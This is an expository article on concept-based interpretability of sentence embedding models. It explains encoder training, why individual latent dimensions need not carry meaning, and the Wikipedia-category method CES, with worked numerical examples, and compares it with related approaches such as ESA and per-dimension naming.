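# Concept-based interpretability of sentence embedding models

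## What is a sentence embedding, and why can its numbers not be read directly?

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The neural network that produces it is called a sentence encoder (or a text encoder or embedding model). It accepts a text of any length, from a phrase to a document, and returns a list of fixed length, usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings should receive similar lists. Search engines rely on this to find documents that match a query in meaning even when they share few words with it. Developers also use embeddings to sort texts by topic and to fetch passages for a chatbot to use.

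The list of numbers is the text's latent vector, and each position in it is a latent dimension. The dimensions have no labels, so when an encoder rates two documents as close, nobody can tell why from the numbers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible reasons: the texts may mean the same thing, cover related subjects, or merely share words, or one may be relevant to the other.

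Concept-based interpretability converts such a vector into scores for concepts that people can name, such as "viruses" or "team sports". *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) lists debugging an encoder, comparing it with alternatives and detecting its hidden biases among the practical reasons for doing this.

### From tokens to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of transformer layers then updates each token's vector using information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". BERT, a 2018 Google language model that several sentence encoders build on, has 12 layers in its base size and 24 in its large size. The last layer still outputs one vector per token, so a long paragraph produces hundreds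 of vectors.

Pooling reduces the token vectors to a single vector. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried three pooling methods on BERT: keeping only the output for the special token that BERT places at the start of every text, taking the largest value at each coordinate across all tokens, and averaging the token vectors. They made averaging the default, and later encoders have mostly kept it. Averaging loses information because different sets of token vectors can have the same average. For example, (1, 3) and (3, 1) average to (2, 2), and so do (0, 1) and (4, 3).

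To compare two texts, one then takes the cosine similarity of their latent vectors, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have cosine 1, perpendicular vectors 0, and opposite vectors −1. Some encoders scale every output to length 1, which makes the numerator equal to the cosine. The scores are useful mainly for ranking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, note that absolute similarity values are hard to interpret, so evaluations of encoders usually check whether the scores follow the same order as human ratings.

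### Training that pulls similar texts together

Averaging BERT's output vectors without further training produces poor sentence embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych tested this on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, measuring the rank correlation between cosines and ratings, times 100. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, below the 61.32 for averaged vectors from GloVe, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT was trained to predict missing words, which doesn't require the angle between two averaged vectors to reflect how similar the sentences are in meaning.

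BERT could already score the similarity of two sentences well when it processed them together, but this requires a separate run for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs and 65 hours on one graphics processor. Their encoder, SBERT, runs once per sentence and takes about five seconds in total.

They trained it in a paired set-up. Two copies of BERT with identical weights each read one sentence and output pooled vectors u and v. The pairs come from two collections, about a million pairs in all, in which each pair carries one of three labels: the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Sentence Transformers' *Natural Language Inference*, a page of documentation for the software library that grew out of SBERT, gives an example of entailment: a soccer game with several males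 playing, and some men playing a sport. A small classifier receives u, v and the coordinate-by-coordinate difference |u − v|, and has to predict the label:

o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training corrects both the classifier and BERT after each wrong prediction. After training, the classifier is discarded, and users compare u and v by cosine similarity. The base-size SBERT scored 74.89 on the similarity tests, twenty points above plain averaging.

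The cosine appears nowhere in that training objective, and the library's own documentation now describes the good results as "rather coincidental". Later encoders use contrastive training, which works on the cosine directly. The training data are pairs of related texts, such as a question q and a passage p that answers it. For each pair the other passages in the same batch serve as wrong answers, and the loss is

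L = −log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the right passage and all the wrong ones. The loss falls when q moves closer to its partner and away from the rest. The temperature τ sets how much small differences count. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.01, so a passage with cosine 0.80 weighs about 148 times as much as one with cosine 0.75.

In *Sentence-T5*, Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021) started from Google's T5 language model. Its averaged outputs scored 55.97 on the same similarity tests, hardly better than BERT's. Contrastive training, first on two billion question–answer pairs and then on 275,000 examples from the entailment data, raised the base-size model's score to 83.34.

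Which texts an encoder treats as similar depends on its training pairs. An encoder trained on forum data learns to place a question next to its answer, though the two say different things. The entailment data can also supply hard negatives, which are texts that look alike on the surface but should be placed apart. For the soccer game, the library's documentation uses a group of men playing baseball as the hard negative, though a person sorting texts by topic would put the two together. Two encoders trained on different pairs may therefore represent the same text as expressing different concepts without either being defective.

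### The encoders that recur

Results in this field are specific to particular checkpoints, which are saved sets of trained weights. Five checkpoints appear repeatedly. Simhi and Markovitch used SBERT, SRoBERTa and ST5.

| Encoder | Checkpoint | Underlying network | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | bert-base-nli-mean-tokens | BERT-base | about 1 million labelled sentence pairs |
| SRoBERTa | all-distilroberta-v1 | DistilRoBERTa | more than 1 billion text pairs |
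| ST5 | sentence-t5-large | encoder half of T5-large | 2 billion question–answer pairs, then 275,000 entailment examples |
| E5 | e5-large-v2 | BERT-large | about 270 million text pairs from the web, then labelled data |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | not public | not public |

The name SRoBERTa has been used for different models. Reimers and Gurevych gave it to versions of RoBERTa, a retrained BERT, that they had trained on the same labelled pairs as SBERT. Simhi and Markovitch use it for all-distilroberta-v1, which is built on a smaller network, DistilRoBERTa. That network has 6 layers and 82 million parameters, compared with 125 million parameters for RoBERTa-base, according to Microsoft's *distilroberta-base* model page. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists more than a billion training pairs for all-distilroberta-v1, about a thousand times as many as SBERT had.

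SBERT is the weakest of the five models on paper, and its family is no longer in use. The Hugging Face page for *bert-base-nli-cls-token*, a sister checkpoint that pools by the start token, carries a warning to avoid the model because its embeddings are of low quality. The E5 row gives the recipe from the 2022 paper, but e5-large-v2 is a later checkpoint of that family. SBERT, SRoBERTa and ST5 differ in network, data and training objective, so a difference between their concepts does not by itself show which of these caused it.

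*A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) selected encoders from the top of the public MTEB leaderboard, where the models included the open-weight KaLM Embedding v2, Qwen3 Embedding 8B and LLaMA Embed Nemotron 8B, and the proprietary Gemini Embedding 001, Voyage v3 Large and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The three open-weight models output 3,840 or 4,096 numbers per text, at least five times as many as SBERT's 768.

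### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per text, and two texts have the latent vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A quarter turn of the plane sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the vectors become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is still 0 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, but the first coordinate has changed from 1 to 0 for the first text and from 0.6 to −0.8 for the second. Someone who read the first coordinate as "how much this text is about sport" would now conclude that neither text is about sport, although the two texts are as similar as before.

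The same holds in 768 dimensions. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity, so (Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b, and lengths stay the same. Applying one rotation to all of an encoder's outputs would not change which documents a search returns or their order. The contrastive loss would not change either, because it depends on the embeddings only through their cosines. Nothing in the loss therefore determines which of the infinitely many rotated sets of axes training produces.

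The rotation argument shows that axes need not carry meaning, but some axes in a given encoder may still do so. The argument therefore does not establish the common view, stated in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), that individual dimensions are not interpretable and that meaning lies in the geometry they form together. Training can also depend on the choice of axes. SBERT's classifier uses |u − v|, which is computed one coordinate at a time, so rotating the embeddings changes it. AdamW, which Wang and colleagues used to train E5, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it can favour some axes even where the loss does not. Experiments are needed to determine whether the dimensions of a particular encoder can be read.

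If an encoder's axes are unreadable, rotating them might produce readable ones. Simhi and Markovitch cite several earlier attempts to do this for word vectors, and they consider it an advantage that such rotations lose no information.

### More features than dimensions

Such a search cannot fully succeed if the encoder represents more properties than it has dimensions. Researchers call these properties features, and they call this arrangement superposition. In superposition, each feature has its own direction, there are more directions than axes, and each direction spreads over many coordinates.

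A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Let "sport" point along (1, 0), "medicine" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "law" along (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A text about sport alone has the vector (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only sport is positive. A text about sport and medicine has the sum of their vectors, (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so only the two correct features are positive. A text about all three has the vector (0, 0), which loses the information about its topics. Three features can therefore share two dimensions as long as all three rarely occur together.

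The first coordinate alone is of little use here because it is −0.5 for both medicine and law. Rotating the axes would not fix this, because three features cannot each have their own axis when there are only two axes.

A high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane. In 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.04 in absolute value, so many thousands fit with little interference between any two. Most texts also touch on few of the subjects an encoder can distinguish, which further limits interference. Superposition is therefore possible, but the geometry does not prove that a trained encoder uses it.

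### Concept spaces

However the encoder arranges information internally, readers need named dimensions to interpret an embedding. In a concept space, each dimension stands for a concept that people can name. A text's conceptual vector is its representation in this space, with one number for the strength of each concept. Philosophers and psychologists know a similar term from Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces (2000). In his theory, concepts are regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities, whereas here the concepts are the dimensions.

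One way to get such a space is to list the concepts in advance and measure how close a text's latent vector lies to each. CES, a method by Simhi and Markovitch, does this with categories from Wikipedia. The approach needs no further training and works on any encoder that turns texts into vectors, but the result can only include concepts on the list. Simhi and Markovitch's list covers topics, so they left sentiment analysis out of their tests.

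Researchers can also learn the dimensions from data. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a network that learns to rebuild latent vectors from a few active features at a time. It may find distinctions that nobody thought to list, but its features have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

The remaining approach is to build a new embedding whose dimensions are readable from the start, for example by having a language model answer a fixed set of yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it is about sports. Opitz and colleagues judge that such embeddings do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary encoders, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that suits all texts. Building a readable embedding also does not make the vectors of existing models such as SBERT or E5 any easier to interpret.

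## How is a vector turned into a list of named concepts?

An encoder accepts any text, so CES (Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces) uses the same encoder for texts and for the names of concepts, such as "Team sports". The latent vector for a concept's name is its concept embedding. CES scores a text on each concept in a list by how close the text's latent vector is to that concept embedding. These scores form the text's conceptual vector.

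### The calculation

Simhi and Markovitch write f for the encoder, c₁, …, cₙ for the concepts, and τ for the rule that turns a concept into text, for instance by using its name. The method has three steps:

1. Run the encoder on the text of every concept. This gives n concept embeddings, ĉᵢ = f(τ(cᵢ)), which the user can store and reuse.
2. Compute the similarity between the text's latent vector l and each concept embedding.
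3. Output the n similarities in a fixed order.

As a formula:

CES(l) = ⟨sim(l, ĉ₁), sim(l, ĉ₂), …, sim(l, ĉₙ)⟩

Any similarity measure can take the place of sim, and Simhi and Markovitch use the cosine.

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers per text and there are three concepts, with concept embeddings SPAIN = (1, 0), SPORT = (0, 1) and TEAMS = (0.28, 0.96). A text about a Spanish football club has the latent vector l = (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product:

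- SPAIN: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60
- SPORT: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- TEAMS: 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.936

The conceptual vector is (0.60, 0.80, 0.936), so the concepts in order of strength are TEAMS, SPORT, SPAIN. TEAMS comes first because its direction is mostly sport with a little Spain, which puts it only about 21 degrees from the text's vector.

When all vectors have length 1, a single matrix multiplication produces all the scores:

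CES(l) = M · l

M has one row per concept and one column per latent dimension, and row i is the concept embedding ĉᵢ. In the example, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.28, 0.96). With 768 concepts and 768 latent dimensions, computing M · l takes about 590,000 multiplications, which is very little work compared with running the encoder. If the length of l isn't 1, M · l gives the cosines multiplied by that length, and dividing by it recovers them.

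Column j of M holds the cosine between the j-th latent axis and each concept. In the example, the second axis has cosine 0 with SPAIN, 1 with SPORT and 0.96 with TEAMS. CES uses all of these cosines, so it doesn't need to match each axis to a single concept.

### What the scores keep and what they lose

The three scores in the example determine l completely, since the first two are its coordinates. For other lists of concepts, one recovers l from the scores by solving a set of linear equations. The solution is l = M⁺ · CES(l), where M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of M. *Concept Layers* (2025) uses this step to convert concept scores back into latent vectors inside a language model. The recovery is exact only if the concept embeddings span the latent space. This requires at least as many concepts as latent dimensions, so 37 scores are not enough to recover a 768-dimensional vector.

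People usually read only the names of the highest-scoring concepts, but those names alone don't determine l. In the example, every latent vector between 45 and about 82 degrees from the first axis gives the order TEAMS, SPORT, SPAIN. Two texts near opposite ends of that range get identical lists even though their cosine similarity is only about 0.80.

The concept space also changes how similar texts are. For example, two texts with the latent vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Their conceptual vectors are (1, 0, 0.28) and (0, 1, 0.96), with dot product 0.2688 and lengths of about 1.04 and 1.39, so their cosine in the concept space is about 0.19. The cosine is higher there because both texts score above zero on TEAMS.

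For two latent vectors a and b, the dot product in the concept space is

(Ma) · (Mb) = aᵀ (MᵀM) b

The conceptual vectors preserve the cosines of all pairs only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity matrix. In the example, MᵀM has the rows (1.0784, 0.2688) and (0.2688, 1.9216). The 0.2688 comes entirely from TEAMS, which overlaps with both other concepts. The 1.9216 is larger than the 1.0784 because the list covers sport almost twice. A list with fifty categories about disease and one about music would likewise give differences in disease more weight than differences in music. It is therefore better to compare texts by their cosine in the latent space and use the conceptual vectors for interpretation.

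CES also assumes that a single point can represent a concept and that the cosine between two points reflects how closely they are related in meaning. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) states both assumptions for models that embed images and text together. With a sentence encoder, the point for a concept is the embedding of a phrase of a few words, but the texts to explain may be whole articles. If the encoder saw few such short phrases in training, it may embed them poorly, and CES would then give the wrong names to texts that the encoder embeds well.

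One concept always scores highest, even when nothing on the list fits. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a related method that labels a model's internal components by their cosine to embedded concept names and leaves a component unlabelled if its best cosine falls below a threshold. When searching for a concept, the method can also subtract the similarity to a "null" embedding that represents background noise. CES has neither safeguard, and a user who added a threshold would have to set it separately for each encoder because absolute cosines differ so much between them.

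### Where the concepts come from

CES accepts any list of concepts. Simhi and Markovitch took theirs from Wikipedia's category graph, which links each category to its parents. They chose it because it is broad and deep, and covers the same subject at several levels of detail. Their results can't include categories created after 2020, because they used a copy of Wikipedia from that year. Processing the full copy took several days and up to 100 gigabytes of memory.

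The graph can order categories from general to specific only if its links mean "is a kind of". Here, category A is a kind of category B if every object that belongs to A also belongs to B. Wikipedia's links often don't meet this definition. For example, "Firefox OS" is a subcategory of "Smartphones", though an operating system is not a phone, and "Obesity" is a subcategory of "Nutrition".

Wikipedia doesn't label its links, so Simhi and Markovitch estimate which ones are sound. They reason that the true subcategories of a parent should resemble each other, and they measure resemblance by shared parents. For a category c with parent p, the siblings are p's other subcategories. The siblings score of the link is

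score(p, c) = average over siblings s of |parents(c) ∩ parents(s)| / |parents(c)|

As an invented case, let "Obesity" have three parents: "Metabolic disorders", "Risk factors" and "Nutrition". Each parent has two other subcategories.

| Parent of "Obesity" | Share of Obesity's parents that each sibling has | Siblings score |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic disorders | Diabetes 2/3, Gout 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Risk factors | Diabetes 2/3, Smoking 1/3 | 0.50 |
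| Nutrition | Vitamins 1/3, Cooking 1/3 | 0.33 |

"Diabetes" is under both "Metabolic disorders" and "Risk factors", which raises the scores of the links from "Obesity" to those two categories. "Vitamins" and "Cooking" share only "Nutrition" with "Obesity", so that link scores lowest. Simhi and Markovitch then remove the weakest 35% of each category's parent links. "Obesity" has three, so it loses one, the link to "Nutrition".

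The score is a heuristic that measures whether a category is similar to a parent's other subcategories, so subcategories that editors have all misfiled in the same way would score well. Simhi and Markovitch first called it the "is-a score" and later the siblings score, which describes the calculation better. Because the 35% cut is relative to each category, it also removes good links from well-placed categories and leaves most of the bad links in badly placed ones.

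After the cut, the depth of a category is the length of the shortest path from the graph's root to it. C¹ is the set of all categories at depth 1, C² the set at depth 2, and so on. C¹ has 37 concepts. Many are broad subjects such as "Law", "Sports" and "Health", but some, such as "World", "Life" and "Concepts", could apply to almost any text. C² has 706 concepts and C³ has 3,467.

### Refining the list for a set of texts

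A fixed depth gives every subject the same level of detail. Someone studying medical abstracts needs fine distinctions between diseases but hardly any between sports, and moving the whole list one level deeper adds thousands of concepts they will never use. It's also hard to know in advance which depth a task requires.

Simhi and Markovitch therefore wrote an algorithm, selective deepening, that refines the list only where a given set of texts calls for it. Its inputs are those guiding texts and a target size. It runs as follows:

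1. Start with the 37 concepts of C¹.
2. If the list has reached the target size, stop and return it.
3. Compute the conceptual vector of every guiding text with the current list, and average these vectors.
4. Find the concept with the highest average score.
5. Rank the subcategories of that concept by their siblings scores and take the best p%.
6. Add them to the list, keep the parent as well, and return to line 2.

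The resulting list is called C*. Its target size in most experiments was 768, to match the number of latent dimensions in SRoBERTa, though much smaller lists reportedly worked almost as well. Every concept score still depends on the whole latent vector, so individual concepts don't correspond to individual dimensions.

A parent concept stays on the list after the loop expands it, and it may still have the highest average score in the next round. The algorithm as written would then add the same subcategories again and never finish, so an implementation has to skip concepts it has already expanded. The list can also end up slightly larger than the target because each round adds a whole batch. Line 3 uses the encoder's own similarities, so two encoders can produce different lists from the same guiding texts. Comparing encoders on equal terms requires giving them all the same list.

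Where the guiding texts carry class labels, the algorithm can use those too. It then picks the concept to expand by a weighted sum of the average score and the concept's entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are among the texts that score highest on that concept. Suppose "Business" is the top concept for ten news articles, of which five carry the label "business" and five the label "world". The entropy is

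−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

If "Sports" is the top concept for ten articles all labeled "sports", its entropy is 0. If "Sports" and "Business" have equal average scores, the algorithm expands "Business" first because its subcategories might separate the two classes.

### How to word a concept

The encoder processes only the words that τ produces, so a concept's vector depends on how the concept is worded. Simhi and Markovitch use only the category name, which averages 4.25 words. Some names are long enough to be clear on their own, such as "Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic", but others are single words with several senses.

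Simhi and Markovitch also tried an alternative wording function. They trained one classifier on latent vectors and another on conceptual vectors, and measured how often the two assigned a text to the same class. Across seven collections of texts, the alternative wording changed this agreement by at most 0.01. This is good evidence that wording matters little for sorting texts into broad classes, but weaker evidence about the lists that people read, because a classifier uses all 768 scores and can perform equally well when a few names near the top change places.

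### One sentence at each depth

Simhi and Markovitch use a sentence from a CNN article, "This is now a very contagious virus", to show how the choice of concept list affects the output. Every column uses SRoBERTa as the encoder, so the latent vector is always the same. For C*, the guiding texts were the first ten sentences of each CNN article they used. The numbers in brackets give each concept's depth.

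| Rank | C¹ | C² | C³ | C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass media | Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic | Viruses | Viruses (3) |
| 2 | People | Global health | Infectious diseases | Disease outbreaks (3) |
| 3 | Health | Health disasters | Disease outbreaks | Virus taxonomy (4) |
| 4 | Culture | Reproduction | Vaccination | COVID-19 pandemic in Europe (5) |
| 5 | World | Evolution | Viral marketing | COVID-19 pandemic in Asia (5) |

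In the C¹ column, "Health" comes third, behind "Mass media" and "People", and a reader who saw only the column's five names could not guess that the sentence is about a disease. The subject becomes clear at depth 2, although "Reproduction" and "Evolution" fit only loosely, and it appears by name in C³.

"Viral marketing" ranks fifth on C³, which is an obvious mistake to a human reader, but the scores aren't enough to identify the cause. SRoBERTa may treat "viral" and "virus" as related whatever the context, which would be a real weakness of the encoder, or the two-word name may give it too little context to place the concept correctly.

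The refinement can leave a well-fitting concept out of C*, as a comparison with C³ shows. Each CES score depends only on the text and one concept, so a concept that appears on both lists has the same score on each. "Infectious diseases" scores higher than "Disease outbreaks" on C³ and would also rank above it on C*. But only "Viruses" ranks above "Disease outbreaks" there, so "Infectious diseases" must be missing from C*, even though the encoder scores it higher than four of the five concepts in that column. The algorithm either never expanded the parent of "Infectious diseases" or did not select "Infectious diseases" among the best p% of subcategories.

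Greater depth doesn't always help. For a sentence about the search for life on Mars and ocean worlds, C² puts "Life in space" first. C³ starts well with "Extraterrestrial life" but continues with "Mesozoic life", "Paleozoic life", "Explorers" and "Polar exploration". C³ contains only categories at depth 3, so it can't include "Life in space", which is at depth 2. C* mixes depths and puts "Life in space" first again, followed by "Hypothetical life forms", also from depth 2. Simhi and Markovitch picked these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often C* gives the better list.

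### What a list of topics leaves out

Wikipedia's categories sort articles by subject, so the list has no category for praise or complaint. A positive and a negative review of a film would probably both score highest on film categories. The list also lacks categories for other properties that have little to do with subject, such as whether a text is a question or an assertion, or formal or casual.

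The concept scores lose such properties, as happens if we add a third latent dimension for sentiment to the earlier example. The three concepts are neutral, so they have a 0 in that position: SPAIN = (1, 0, 0), SPORT = (0, 1, 0) and TEAMS = (0.28, 0.96, 0). A happy report on a football match has the latent vector (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and an angry one has (0.6, 0.64, −0.48). The encoder separates them clearly, with a cosine of about 0.54. But both get the scores 0.60, 0.64 and 0.78, so they are identical in the concept space.

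Real category names are unlikely to be perfectly neutral. "Health disasters" sounds gloomier than "Global health", so some sentiment information may remain as small differences spread over many scores. A classifier might be able to use those differences, but a person reading the top five names would not see them. A property's absence from the list of concepts is therefore no evidence that the encoder does not represent it.

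Users can fill such gaps by adding concepts. Each new concept adds one row to M and doesn't change the existing scores. A row for "Praise" might not separate happy texts from angry ones, because that depends on where the encoder places the word. Users would have to test this on texts whose sentiment they already know.

### Where the method comes from

In 2007, long before neural sentence encoders existed, Gabrilovich and Markovitch represented a text by how strongly it was associated with Wikipedia articles (*Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis*). Their method, Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), treats each article as a concept and measures the association by counting words.

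Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2009), in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*, describe the procedure in full. They build a table with one row per word and one column per article, and fill it with the weights

T[i, j] = (1 + log count(i, j)) × log(n / dfᵢ)

count(i, j) is the number of times word i occurs in article j, n is the number of articles, and dfᵢ is the number of articles that contain word i. The weight is 0 if the word doesn't occur in the article. It's also 0 for a word that occurs in every article, because log(n/n) = 0, so words like "the" have no influence. The table is then rescaled to compensate for differences in article length. Each row of the rescaled table is the concept vector of a word, and the concept vector of a text is the average of the rows for all its words.

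Averaging the words' weights helps with ambiguous words. Gabrilovich and Markovitch use the sentence "I purchased a mouse and a screen". Suppose "mouse" has weight 0.6 on an article about rodents and 0.5 on one about computers, while "screen" has 0.6 on an article about windows and 0.5 on the computer article. The averages are 0.3 for rodents, 0.3 for windows and 0.5 for computers, so the intended sense has the highest average even though it was the weaker sense of each word.

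ESA first used 171,332 Wikipedia articles as concepts. These were left from a November 2005 copy of 910,989 articles after short or poorly linked articles and pages about specific dates were discarded. A March 2006 copy gave 241,393 concepts. With the larger set, the correlation between ESA's similarity scores and human judgments was 0.75 for word pairs and 0.72 for document pairs, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the best earlier methods tested.

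ESA and CES produce the same kind of output, but only CES's output describes the encoder. ESA computes its scores from word counts in Wikipedia, so they are the same whichever encoder is being studied. CES uses the encoder's own similarities instead, so its scores depend on how that encoder arranges texts. CES also needs much less text per concept, because it uses a name of a few words instead of an article.

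Results from ESA suggest that overlapping concepts could be a problem for CES. Gabrilovich and Markovitch also built a version of ESA on the Open Directory Project, a hierarchical catalogue of websites, and its correlation for word pairs was only 0.65. They argue that the axes of a concept space should be as independent as possible, but in a hierarchy a category overlaps with its own subcategories. They also blame noise in the catalogued web pages, so the drop can't be attributed to overlap alone. Selective deepening creates the same overlap by keeping each parent next to its children. When Simhi and Markovitch deleted the parents instead, the agreement between their classifiers changed by at most 0.02, but these were random forests, which cope well with redundant inputs. The test didn't measure the distortion of cosines between texts, which overlap can make worse.

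### Learning the mapping instead

CES takes its scores directly from cosines. In *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019) had earlier treated cosine scoring as a baseline to improve on. They trained a three-layer network to predict a word's concepts from its vector in word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. Given the vector for "chair", for example, the network should activate "furniture" and "seat".

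The training labels came from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a database that links words to concepts with probabilities. Schwarzenberg and colleagues scored how well a word i represents a concept c as

rep(i, c) = P(c | i) × P(i | c)

The score is high only when both factors are high. "Thing" fits a chair, but a chair is a very improbable example of a thing, so the product is small. This favours concepts that are neither very general nor very specific. Only concepts with at least 100 sufficiently representative words were kept, which left 637.

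For the word "listening", which was not in the network's training data, cosine scoring gave fairly high scores to many concepts, including unrelated ones such as "personality", "filling" and "great". The network suppressed these and activated fewer concepts, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues judged its top 25 a better fit than the top 25 by cosine. A trained network can give a low score to a concept whose vector happens to lie near the word's and a high score to one whose vector lies far away, which cosine scoring cannot do.

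However, the network's overall accuracy was poor. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that the network finds, was 0.22 out of 1. The score was 0.81 for "province" but 0 for "location", "dish" and "meal". Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that concepts with sharp boundaries are easier to learn, but they could not explain the failures on food. They tested only single words, so the network's advantage over cosines may not carry over to sentence encoders, which are often trained to optimise the cosine directly.

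*Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases* (Idahl, Khosla and Anand, 2019) studies node embeddings, which assign a vector to each node of a network according to its links. The nodes are Wikipedia pages. Because the embedding method processes only links, it cannot embed a concept's name, such as "theoretical physicists". The paper therefore uses YAGO, a database that sorts Wikipedia's subjects into classes, and represents each concept by the average vector of its members. A page scores well on a concept if its vector is close to that average.

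For Albert Einstein this put the right concepts ahead of the wrong ones, but the scores were nearly equal. Idahl and colleagues then trained a separate linear projection for each concept, using triplets of pages in which a and p belong to the concept and n does not:

loss = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

Here d is the distance after projection, and the loss is 0 when n is farther from a than p is by at least the margin m. The margin grows with the distance in YAGO's hierarchy between n and the concept. If the concept is "theoretical physicist", the margin is 1 when n is another kind of physicist and 2 when n is a scientist outside physics. With DeepWalk, one of the two types of node embedding tested, the projection produced a wide gap between concepts that applied and concepts that did not, but this was shown on only two pages, those of Einstein and Donald Trump. Training errors were reported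 for more concepts and were higher for broad ones such as "person" than for narrow ones such as "theoretical physicist".

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) presents a method that lies between these networks and CES. It works on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space, and computes concept scores with a single matrix, as CES does. However, it adjusts the matrix by training, whereas CES fixes each row in advance by encoding a concept's name.

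Simhi and Markovitch wrote in a 2023 summary of their work that other ways of mapping latent vectors to concepts still needed testing. A trained mapping can bring out information that plain cosines miss, but its output is harder to interpret as a description of the encoder. If a trained network links "chair" to "furniture", the link may come as much from the labels in its training data as from the vector. CES uses no such labels, and its scores depend only on the encoder and on the choice and wording of the concepts.

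## Can each latent dimension be given a concept of its own?

The most direct way to read a latent vector would be to name every coordinate, so that, for example, a high value in position 212 always meant "football". Simhi and Markovitch call this approach Dimension Meaning Assignment (DMA). They built it only as a baseline for testing CES.

### Naming the existing axes

To construct DMA, Simhi and Markovitch ran 10,000 frequent English words through SRoBERTa, which gave a vector of 768 numbers for each word. They named each dimension after the word with the highest value in that position, using each word at most once. A second version takes the names from the 3,467 Wikipedia categories of C³. To interpret a text, one lists the names of the dimensions where its latent vector has the highest values.

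In the earlier example, the concepts were SPAIN = (1, 0), SPORT = (0, 1) and TEAMS = (0.28, 0.96). DMA names the first axis SPAIN and the second SPORT, so it describes the text about a Spanish football club, at (0.6, 0.8), as "SPORT, SPAIN". TEAMS scored highest under CES but can't appear in this description, because both axes already have names.

The names also depend on the orientation of the axes. Rotating the plane by a quarter turn puts SPAIN at (0, 1), SPORT at (−1, 0) and TEAMS at (−0.96, 0.28). SPAIN now has the highest value on both axes. If the second axis is named SPAIN, the first has to be named TEAMS, whose value there is −0.96, so the axis points almost directly away from the concept it is named after. The text moves to (−0.8, 0.6) and its description becomes "SPAIN, TEAMS", but its CES scores stay the same.

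A column of the CES matrix M describes a dimension more fully than DMA does, because it lists the axis's cosine with every concept. DMA keeps only one entry of that column and discards the rest, many of which may be almost as large. If the coordinates of word vectors behaved like random numbers, the best of 10,000 words would have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given axis and the runner-up about 0.13, so the axis would be about 82 degrees from the word it was named after. Real coordinates aren't random, but the full column shows whether one concept stands out and which concepts have the most negative cosines.

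Readable names for the dimensions do not necessarily explain the encoder. Simhi and Markovitch imagine a method that assigns 768 random words to the dimensions. A classifier trained on the renamed dimensions would agree perfectly with the original one, since only the labels have changed. People could read every name but would learn nothing about the encoder. When Simhi and Markovitch tested the real DMA, it mostly matched the encoder's classifications less well than CES did.

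In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for meaning in single coordinates without first assigning them concepts. They had a language model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several properties, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. They then averaged BERT's token vectors for each sentence and scored every coordinate from 0 to 1 by how reliably it separated the two sentences. For negation, 13 coordinates scored 0.8 or more, and dimension 544 reached 0.9987. A simple classifier that used only high-scoring coordinates picked out the negated sentence with 93% accuracy, compared with 50% for pairs of unrelated sentences.

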